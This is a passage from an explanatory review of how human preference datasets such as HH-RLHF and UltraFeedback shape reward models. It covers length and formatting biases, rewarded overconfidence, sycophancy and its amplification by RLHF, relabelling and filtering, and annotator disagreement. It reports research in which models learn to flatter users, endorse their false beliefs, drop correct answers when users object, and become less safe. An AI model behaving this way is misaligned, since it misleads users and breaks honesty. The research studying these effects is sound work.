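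Value Imprint's classifier assigned almost the same mix of values to chosen and rejected texts. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.76% of both. This doesn't show that crowdworkers were indifferent to values, because the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair share most of the same conversation and will usually fall into the same category whatever the final replies contain. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, or word fragments, per text. If it cut off the end of longer conversations, as such programs usually do, it sometimes received identical text for both halves of a pair. Value Imprint is therefore better evidence of the subjects HH-RLHF covers than of what its labels reward.

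In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined a reward model instead, comparing two versions released by OpenAssistant. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 marked each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points of reward went with each feature, a number they call its feature imprint.

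Adding HH-RLHF to the training data raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2, and lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. So the labels taught a reward model to favour what GPT-4 considered harmless, despite the many poor "harmless" answers that Chehbouni and colleagues found.

After this training, the model still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of the pairs. Noise in the human labels probably explains some of those cases. When both reward models scored the crowdworker's choice higher, GPT-4 also preferred it 86% of the time, excluding pairs where it found no difference. When both scored that choice lower, GPT-4 preferred it only 34% of the time. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so many of the labels may record a choice between nearly equal texts.

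Tone also affected the scores. Revel and colleagues had a small model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement were about 13% higher when the rewording made the chosen text less positive, and 12% higher when it made the rejected text more positive. These effects are small, but GPT-4 had judged the reworded texts to be as helpful and harmless as the originals.

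Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, looked for written rules that would reproduce the labels. Their method runs Constitutional AI backwards, from labels to principles:

1. A language model reads a labelled pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
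4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers count how often the result matches the original label.
5. They keep the principles that help most.

Findeis and colleagues first tested their method on invented data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and often recovered rules close to the originals. With real data, nobody knows the true rules. They caution that several sets of principles may explain the same labels equally well (the under-specification problem again), and that annotators may not have used any of them.

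Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own on five datasets, taking ten principles from this method and ten features from theirs for each dataset. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also missed Chatbot Arena's preference for unsafe answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, eight principles and only four features remained significant when one regression included both lists, so each method identified some patterns that the other missed.

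### Length and layout

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues investigated how length relates to reward. Movva and colleagues cite that work and treat a preference for longer answers as well known, so their regression controls for length. The win rates in the table above therefore don't measure how much length itself matters.

Findeis and colleagues tested directly whether people prefer longer answers. Where the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied, which was nearly always, it matched 57.1% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. In AlpacaEval's 648 human-labelled comparisons it matched only 52.2%, barely better than guessing. People may have chosen longer answers for the extra information they often contain rather than for their length.

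Layout had a stronger effect, but in fewer pairs. Where the rule "choose the answer with a numbered list" applied, it matched 73.4% of choices in AlpacaEval and 71.6% in PRISM, but it applied to fewer than a fifth of the pairs in either dataset. Findeis and colleagues didn't hold length constant, so some of the apparent preference for lists could be a preference for longer answers.

Movva and colleagues did hold it constant, and layout still mattered. In Community Alignment, answers in prose instead of lists had a win rate 48 points lower, the largest effect they found in that dataset. Yet they estimated that 18% of its annotators preferred paragraphs. A chat model that learns only the average preference will give these people lists too.

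Training can also exaggerate a preference for formatting. In an extreme case, Geng and colleagues' model used 81 headings per answer. The two answers differed in Markdown-style formatting in 45% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, so training on those votes would often reward a model for adding more formatting.

### Sounding sure

Several earlier studies found that people reward confidence. According to Findeis and colleagues, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that annotators sometimes favoured assertiveness over truthfulness. Movva and colleagues cite *Relying on the Unreliable* for the finding that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident. The −14% result for uncertainty is a plausible reason.

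*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models. The researchers made two copies of a single answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The copies were otherwise identical, so any consistent preference had to come from the score.

One test gave two models copies of the same answer with different confidence scores. The models were ArmoRM, the reward model behind the safety scores in *Helpful or Safe?*, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model whose probabilities can serve as rewards. Both consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when annotators had rejected the answer. A sensible judge would prefer a bad answer to come with low confidence.

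Leng and colleagues also asked chat models to rate their own confidence on a multiple-choice test. The ratings varied widely before preference training and were mostly high afterwards. One comparison was between Tulu-2-7B and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, from the model family described in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, whose preference training used UltraFeedback. This is indirect evidence that UltraFeedback can raise the confidence a model expresses, even though honesty was one of the aspects that GPT-4 scored. The other pair of models, trained with a separate reward model, showed the same pattern, so the cause is probably not specific to UltraFeedback.

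Prompts in ordinary preference data rarely ask for a confidence score, so the labels give little direct guidance on what the score should be. Leng and colleagues trained a reward model on copies of the same answer with different confidence scores, teaching it to prefer high scores for chosen answers and low scores for rejected ones. They then used it to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Compared with standard training, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy by 6.44 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. They needed no new human labels because they could make the copies from existing answers.

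### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features predicted held-out choices 71.3% of the time. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model reached about 72%.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the features that best predicted which answer was chosen, though not always the top one. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

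Movva and colleagues' list for HH-RLHF has no feature for agreement, perhaps because their embeddings cover the answers but not the prompts. Including the prompts didn't improve predictions, so they left them out. But "yes, that's right" is sycophantic only if the user has said something false, which is hard to detect without the prompt.

GPT-4 was given the prompts, but its overall preference for an answer may have raised its ratings of that answer's truthfulness and relevance. That would help 23 features predict almost as well as a large reward model, but it would also make the effect of any one feature less certain.

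Sharma and colleagues tested the preference for agreement more directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared a short correction, a fuller correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 chat model, scored the agreeable answer above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the fuller correction above the agreeable answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time.

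Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the fuller correction, though they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the false beliefs themselves, so they had no pride to protect. But they could have been fooled by a good argument, and the researchers had made the agreeable answers unusually persuasive by picking the best of 4,096 drafts.

### How a small bias grows

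A slight preference for agreement in the labels can become a large one in the chat model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They start from the equation behind DPO, with its factor of e^(r/β) for each answer. Suppose every answer that endorses a false claim scores g points higher than every answer that corrects it. The odds of endorsing the claim then change as follows:

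new odds = old odds × e^(g/β)

Suppose the starting model endorses the claim 30% of the time and the reward gap g is only 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators then choose the endorsement just 52.5% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 2.7, so the chat model endorses the claim 54% of the time. If the starting model had endorsed it only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to 2.7%, a much smaller increase for a model that already corrects the user reliably.

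Real answers don't all get the same score. In general, sycophancy increases if, among the starting model's answers to users with false beliefs, those that agree with the user have a higher average e^(r/β) than those that don't. If training is light, comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough.

Even if annotators usually prefer agreeable answers, those answers may not earn a higher average reward. Suppose an agreeable answer is compared with a correction ten times. It has a 60% chance of winning each of the first nine comparisons and a 1% chance of winning the tenth, where the correction is overwhelmingly better. The Bradley-Terry model converts each probability p into a reward gap of log[p/(1 − p)], which is 0.41 for the first nine comparisons and −4.60 for the last. The average is −0.09, so corrections earn a slightly higher reward on average. A few very convincing corrections in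 a dataset could therefore offset many mild preferences for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several drafts made the answers more sycophantic as the number of drafts grew, while on the rest it made them less sycophantic. This difference between prompts may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model.

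Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement, so it changes the chat model as little as possible. But it requires a program that can recognise agreement, including the kind conveyed through selective framing. They did not test the correction in training.

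Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that share it. Of the three datasets, only HH-RLHF routinely had the same person do both, so if the conjecture is right, HH-RLHF should have the strongest bias towards sycophancy. That would also depend on how many crowdworkers believed what they typed, and nobody has compared the three datasets for this bias.

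### Where else sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy may also come from sources other than preference pairs. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and suspected that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had contributed.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of open models through training, measuring 13 versions. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained and present in every later version. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. These later versions came from supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so demonstrations may teach a model to back down before it sees a preference pair.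 A demonstration in which the assistant apologises and accepts a correction is a good example when the user is right, but if demonstrations rarely include users who object wrongly, the model has little chance to learn to tell valid objections from mistaken ones.

Researchers use "sycophancy" for giving way to an objection, praising a poor poem and repeating a user's mistake. These may have different causes, so a result for one may not hold for the others. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and pointed out that researchers had not tested whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

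The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. The update had made the model so flattering that it became unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that attributes such regressions to overweighting short-term preference signals in training.

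That explanation concerns how a company weights its training signals, and neither study connects the update to HH-RLHF, OASST1 or UltraFeedback. Feedback from a product's users also differs from these datasets in who gives it. Someone who rates a reply in a chat app has usually written the prompt, often about something that matters to them, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked replies to strangers' prompts.

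## What happens when the datasets are mixed and relabelled?

Developers often alter a preference dataset before training on it. They combine it with others, drop pairs they distrust, or keep the prompts and regenerate everything else. Two models "trained on UltraFeedback" may therefore have learned from entirely different answers and labels.

Anthropic's terms are used more widely than its comparison data. In Chehbouni and colleagues' survey, many more papers discussed a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than used Anthropic's dataset. UltraFeedback includes scores for helpfulness and honesty, two of Anthropic's three terms, but the scores came from GPT-4, not Anthropic's crowdworkers.

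### A reward model with some of Anthropic's data

The crowdworkers did influence the main reward model built from UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues trained it on GPT-4's labels and three collections of human preferences:

| Source | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 45% |
| Stanford SHP, preferences from online communities | 198,556 | 26% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons | 118,263 | 16% |
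| OpenAI's comparisons of summaries | 92,858 | 12% |
| Total | 749,702 | |

The mix includes Anthropic's helpfulness data because it has conversations with several turns, which UltraFeedback lacks. It includes none of the harmlessness data, although Anthropic's reward models had judged harmlessness badly when trained on too little of it.

Adding the human data raised the reward model's accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 66.7% to 71.0%, and by more on the other two human collections. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons not used in training, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The added data seems mostly to have taught the model the preferences of the particular groups of people it came from.

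Cui and colleagues then used this reward model to train a chat model with reinforcement learning, so some of the crowdworkers' preferences could have influenced that model too. Zephyr's training used GPT-4's scores directly, so Anthropic's data did not influence it by this route.

### What later recipes kept

The Allen Institute for AI used UltraFeedback's method to build preference data for Tülu 3, an open model it released in 2024. Its developers sampled answers from a pool of models and had a language model judge them. Djuhera and colleagues found that the resulting data also overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback.

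The institute's next generation of models kept less of the original data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, for the reasoning version, the developers reused UltraFeedback prompts but replaced both answers in each pair with answers from Qwen models of different ability. They explained that the older method needs a varied pool of models, and few open models at the time showed their reasoning.

Academic researchers are more likely to use the original pairs, often to compare training methods. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) trains on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and first fine-tunes its model on HH-RLHF's chosen answers. If these include the "harmless" ones, the model starts by imitating many answers that Chehbouni and colleagues judged useless or harmful. *LSC-DPO* (2026) uses binarized UltraFeedback and the "base" parts of HH-RLHF, which contain answers from the first and weakest of Anthropic's models. Each LSC-DPO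 run on HH-RLHF takes less than an hour on four GPUs, which helps explain why researchers use the dataset for quick comparisons.

| Model or study | Prompts | Answers | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (2023) | UltraFeedback | Original | GPT-4's original scores |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | A mixture that overlaps with UltraFeedback | A pool of models | A GPT judge |
| Olmo 3, reasoning version (2025) | A mixture that includes UltraFeedback | Stronger and weaker Qwen models | Which model wrote the answer |
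| *LSC-DPO* (2026) | HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback | Original | Original |

Some researchers keep only part of each example. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tests a method that takes the prompts and best answers from UltraFeedback and has the model being trained generate the competing answers. For ordinary DPO, the same study pairs answers with a perfect average score of 5 with answers that scored at least two points lower, so it excludes pairs with similar scores.

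OASST1 is harder to trace. Djuhera and colleagues chose five open preference datasets that appear often in papers and on dataset websites, but did not include OASST1 or HH-RLHF. OASST1's demonstrations may still be part of instruction-tuning mixtures, where they attract less attention than a preference dataset with its own name.

### When model size replaces the judge

Labelling by model size takes little effort, because nobody has to read the answers. It builds on work by Geng and colleagues, who showed that a model can improve by learning the difference between two weak answers. But if one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, any consistent difference between the two models' writing also predicts the label.

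Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well such a habit predicts it:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers in which the larger and smaller models show the habit. If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a rule that picks the answer with headings, and chooses at random when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time. The rule ignores quality, and adding more prompts from the same two models won't weaken the pattern. Using answers from a more varied pool of models can weaken it, because the model that often uses headings will sometimes write the rejected answer.

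Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset made for a small Olmo 2 model, regenerated the answers with one pair of models at a time, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. Training on the original data, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, raised the small model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 percentage points. Training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. For most of the models they tested, using more models to write the answers recovered some of the lost performance, even without a judge.

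Labelling by size can also pass on behaviour that no individual pair shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the version of Olmo 3 for ordinary chat. Its preference data has three parts:

- 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one
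- 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models
- 10,000 pairs from longer conversations

The researchers asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answer in 11 ways. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Training only on the Qwen pairs raised the rate to 35%. Swapping the labels on those pairs, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

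The larger Qwen model was itself 22.5 times as likely to give way as the smaller one. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the pair's ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained model gave way. Yet a search of the preference data found only 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and the assistant did not wrongly give way in any of them.

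Tülu 3's original preference training slightly reduced sycophancy. When researchers kept its prompts but replaced the answers with the Qwen pair's and labelled them by model size, the sycophancy rate more than doubled from its level after supervised fine-tuning. So reusing a dataset's prompts doesn't preserve the effect of its labels. The test covers only one kind of sycophancy, though, and doesn't show whether the model would also overpraise a user's poem.

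### What filtering removes

Djuhera and colleagues kept the original answers in their five datasets and tried to find the bad labels. Scores from the reward model FsfairX contradicted 20–30% of the labels in every dataset except the one with only programming problems. A second reward model gave similar results.

They then built a new mixture, UltraMix, in three steps:

1. They kept pairs with a well-written prompt that was not very easy, in which FsfairX agreed with the label and gave the chosen answer a fairly high score. After removing duplicates, they had 170,000 pairs.
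2. This version did worse than Tülu 3's data on programming and on following precise instructions, so they added 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs.
3. They added 3,000 more pairs, mostly requests for information, and accepted slightly worse prompts.

The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks for two models.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
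| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| Tülu 3's data | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's data and had the highest average score for all eight models tested. But it also draws on more sources, so the gain didn't come from filtering alone. The share of information requests reportedly rose from 33.4% to 38.7% in the last step, but adding 3,000 pairs to 187,000 could raise it to only about 34.5%, so that step may have changed more than the description suggests.

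The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. They can't show whether the filter also removed legitimate preferences.

Suppose 100 people compare a list with an equally good answer in paragraphs, and 82 prefer the list while 18 prefer the paragraphs. This is roughly the split that Movva and colleagues estimated for Community Alignment. If the reward model always scores lists higher, the filter deletes all 18 choices of the paragraphs as though they were mistakes. Before filtering, the Bradley-Terry reward gap that best fits the choices is log(82/18), or about 1.5. After filtering, only choices of the list remain, so no finite gap fits best and training keeps pushing the scores apart.

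Revel and colleagues' results for HH-RLHF give a rough idea of how many deleted labels would be errors. When both of their reward models disagreed with a crowdworker, GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworker in about a third of the cases where it had a preference. Many of the disputed labels may well have been mistakes, but a substantial minority had some support. The loss is different for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 made the original choices, so filtering replaces some of one model's judgements with another's, and neither necessarily represents the people who will use the chatbot.

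### Choosing which answers to compare

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generated new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts with 30 open models instead of cleaning old pairs. A language model scored the answers on UltraFeedback's original four aspects, which do not include harmlessness.

Their main question was which two of the 30 answers to compare. One of their methods, double reverse Thompson sampling, works in a loop:

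1. A group of small neural networks estimates the reward for each answer. How much their estimates differ indicates the uncertainty.
2. The program draws a plausible reward for each answer from this range and picks the answer with the highest one. It draws again and picks the answer with the lowest.
3. The judge scores both answers and labels the one with the higher average as chosen.
4. The networks learn from the new labels before the next batch of prompts.

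Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on each set of pairs with DPO. They also trained separate reward models and tested them on RewardBench 2. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives gains over the starting model.

| Method for picking the pair | Average gain on four chat benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's original pairs | 0.037 | 0.295 |
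| UltraFeedback's method, new answers | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Two random answers | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Highest- and lowest-scored of 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Larger and smaller Qwen models | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The first two rows are almost identical, so newer answers and a new judge made little difference when the researchers kept the old method of picking pairs. Selecting pairs with a large gap in quality made much more difference. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 pairs picked at random or by UltraFeedback's method. This reduces the number of labels needed, but all 30 models still have to answer every prompt. About half of the Thompson method's gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the answers, rather than from tests with fixed solutions.

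The Qwen pair did best in the chat tests, which conflicts with Curci and colleagues' results. Curci and colleagues used different prompts and mostly smaller models, and either difference could matter. The same Qwen data, however, produced poor reward models, and its advantage largely disappeared with two alternatives to DPO. Benchmark scores also wouldn't reveal the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found in models trained on Qwen pairs.

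Favouring large gaps has a drawback similar to that of filtering, because it tends to leave out close calls on which reasonable people might differ. The gap is also only as meaningful as the four scores used to calculate it. Two condolence notes that are equally accurate and helpful would rarely form a pair, even if one was much kinder.

### Where do a model's opinions come from?

Preference training may affect a model's opinions less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through both stages. At each checkpoint, they asked the model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Its classifications matched the researchers' in 92% of a sample of 100.

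The demonstrations strongly affected a small Llama model's stance on immigration. Fine-tuning the model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca instead raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. These changes matched the most common stance in each dataset, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

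Bhatia and colleagues concluded that preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF then changed these stances very little, which is true of many of their results but not all. With UltraFeedback and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, support on climate change rose by 0.27, more than training on Alpaca had shifted support on immigration.

They attributed the mostly small changes to the pairs, whose two answers usually took similar stances and differed more in style. To test this, they made 9,453 new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always the chosen one, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and reinforcement learning with a reward model left it unchanged. Preference training can therefore change the opinions a model expresses if the paired answers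 clearly differ in stance, though the effect depends heavily on the training method.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that Olmo 3's safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. Without training a model, they predicted the changes during DPO by comparing the model's internal activity on the chosen and rejected answers in the preference data. The predicted and actual orderings of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 means identical order. If many of the values depend on whether the model refuses a request, a single shift in refusals could produce much of that correlation.

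Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, traced the changes to more specific features of the same preference data. Like Movva and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder to find what distinguished chosen from rejected answers, but they then trained a Llama model to check their predictions of how much each feature would change. Predictions for features across the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation, while those tied to particular kinds of prompt explained only 58%, partly because many of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

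As predicted, the model became less safe. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) reports that the researchers traced part of the problem to pairs in which the chosen answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Labelling by size can produce such pairs because the larger model's answer is labelled as chosen even if only the smaller model refused. The method also revealed that the model had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for.

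One small experiment tested whether annotators' own traits can also reach a model through harmless conversations. It used PRISM conversations that had not been steered towards values or controversy. The researchers trained four copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, one each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using about 600 pairs per copy labelled by people from that country. They compared the models' answers to international survey questions with public opinion in each country.

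None of the models matched its own country's opinions reliably better than the other countries'. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the apparent advantages were 0.022 for the American model and 0.021 for the British one, while the Chilean and Mexican models did slightly worse on their own countries. All four confidence intervals included zero. The models were very small and the Chilean and Mexican tests had fewer questions, so the tests could have missed a weak effect. The annotators also had much less opportunity to influence the models than Qwen3-32B had with Olmo 3. They only chose between answers written by various models, whereas Qwen3-32B wrote all 125,000 chosen answers in its part of the data.

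## What happens to the labels when annotators disagree?

None of the three main datasets preserves disagreement between people. One crowdworker judged each pair in HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant merged its volunteers' rankings, and GPT-4 alone graded UltraFeedback. Researchers studying why people disagree have had to use other datasets that keep each person's judgement of the same pair.

### Four reasons to disagree

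Two annotators may choose different answers because one made a mistake, the prompt has two reasonable readings, or their tastes or values differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated how common such causes are in MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). It counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the better answer and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

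They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
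| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a database prompt where the user could enter a command. The user could have wanted either one.

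Answer length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators may favour longer answers on average, but they differ a good deal in how much detail they want. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53.

The table has no row for differing values. Disputes over safety come closest, such as whether to answer a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The HelpSteer2 sample had no safety disputes, but this doesn't show that its annotators had the same values. If most prompts concern ordinary tasks, differences in values would rarely affect the labels.

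The last row covers errors in the answers. Some annotators missed these errors, and others may have noticed them but taken them less seriously, so even these disagreements aren't all annotators' mistakes.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that an annotator may also have no preference and pick an answer because the task requires one. MultiPref allowed ties, and according to *ResponseRank* (2025), they made up about 26% of its judgements. A dataset that forced a choice would record many of these ties as preferences.

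### What a 60–40 split can mean

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Two very different populations would produce this number:

| | Mild shared leaning | Two firm groups |
|---|---|---|
| How people choose | Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B |
| Fitted reward gap | 0.41 | 0.41 |
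| Chance that a person makes the same choice twice | 52% | 100% |

Suppose 60% of the labels favour answer A and 40% favour B. If everyone leans slightly towards A, giving everyone A does little harm. But the same split can come from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, and then 40% of users consistently get an answer they would reject. The labels can distinguish these cases only if the dataset records who made each choice and includes repeated judgments by the same people on the same pair, or at least their judgments on several similar pairs.

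Taking a majority vote before training widens the gap. If five people drawn from this population judge each such pair, A wins the vote 68% of the time, and the fitted gap rises to 0.77.

Training can then magnify even the original gap, just as it can magnify a slight bias towards agreement. With β at 0.1, a model that started equally likely to give either answer would end up giving A 98% of the time.

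Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models still leave a large gap between the scores of two answers when annotators disagree about which is better. A smaller gap could limit the damage. They trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict scores from 1 to 5. Its average gap was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 where most of them called a tie.

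A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on every individual judgement in MultiPref, instead of the majority vote, still couldn't identify contested pairs by the small gap between their two rewards. The AUC was 0.438, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. One likely reason is that a big difference in length or format can produce both a large reward gap and real disagreement among annotators.

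Language models used as judges have the same weakness. One picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts they estimated to be most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the compliant answer every time.

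### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they followed.

When annotators disagree, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their comparisons provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it would beat the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

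Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A to B. If the developer had never sampled C, A would have received it instead. The developer's choice of which answers to sample can therefore change which one ranks highest, even when nobody's opinion changes.

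B may be a reasonable winner, since it is nobody's last choice. But the rule gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

The Borda count can do more harm when some people care much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 10, the average benefit of mentioning it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 units. But an answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons with one that doesn't, so its reward is lower by ln 4, or about 1.39.

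Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. They point out that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit despite the disagreement. Careless mistakes spread evenly over the data may come close to meeting this condition, but a consistent difference between rich and poor students doesn't.

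### Predicting a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single score. One version predicts an average and a variance, and the categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context was whether a crowdworker had been judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The reward models scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

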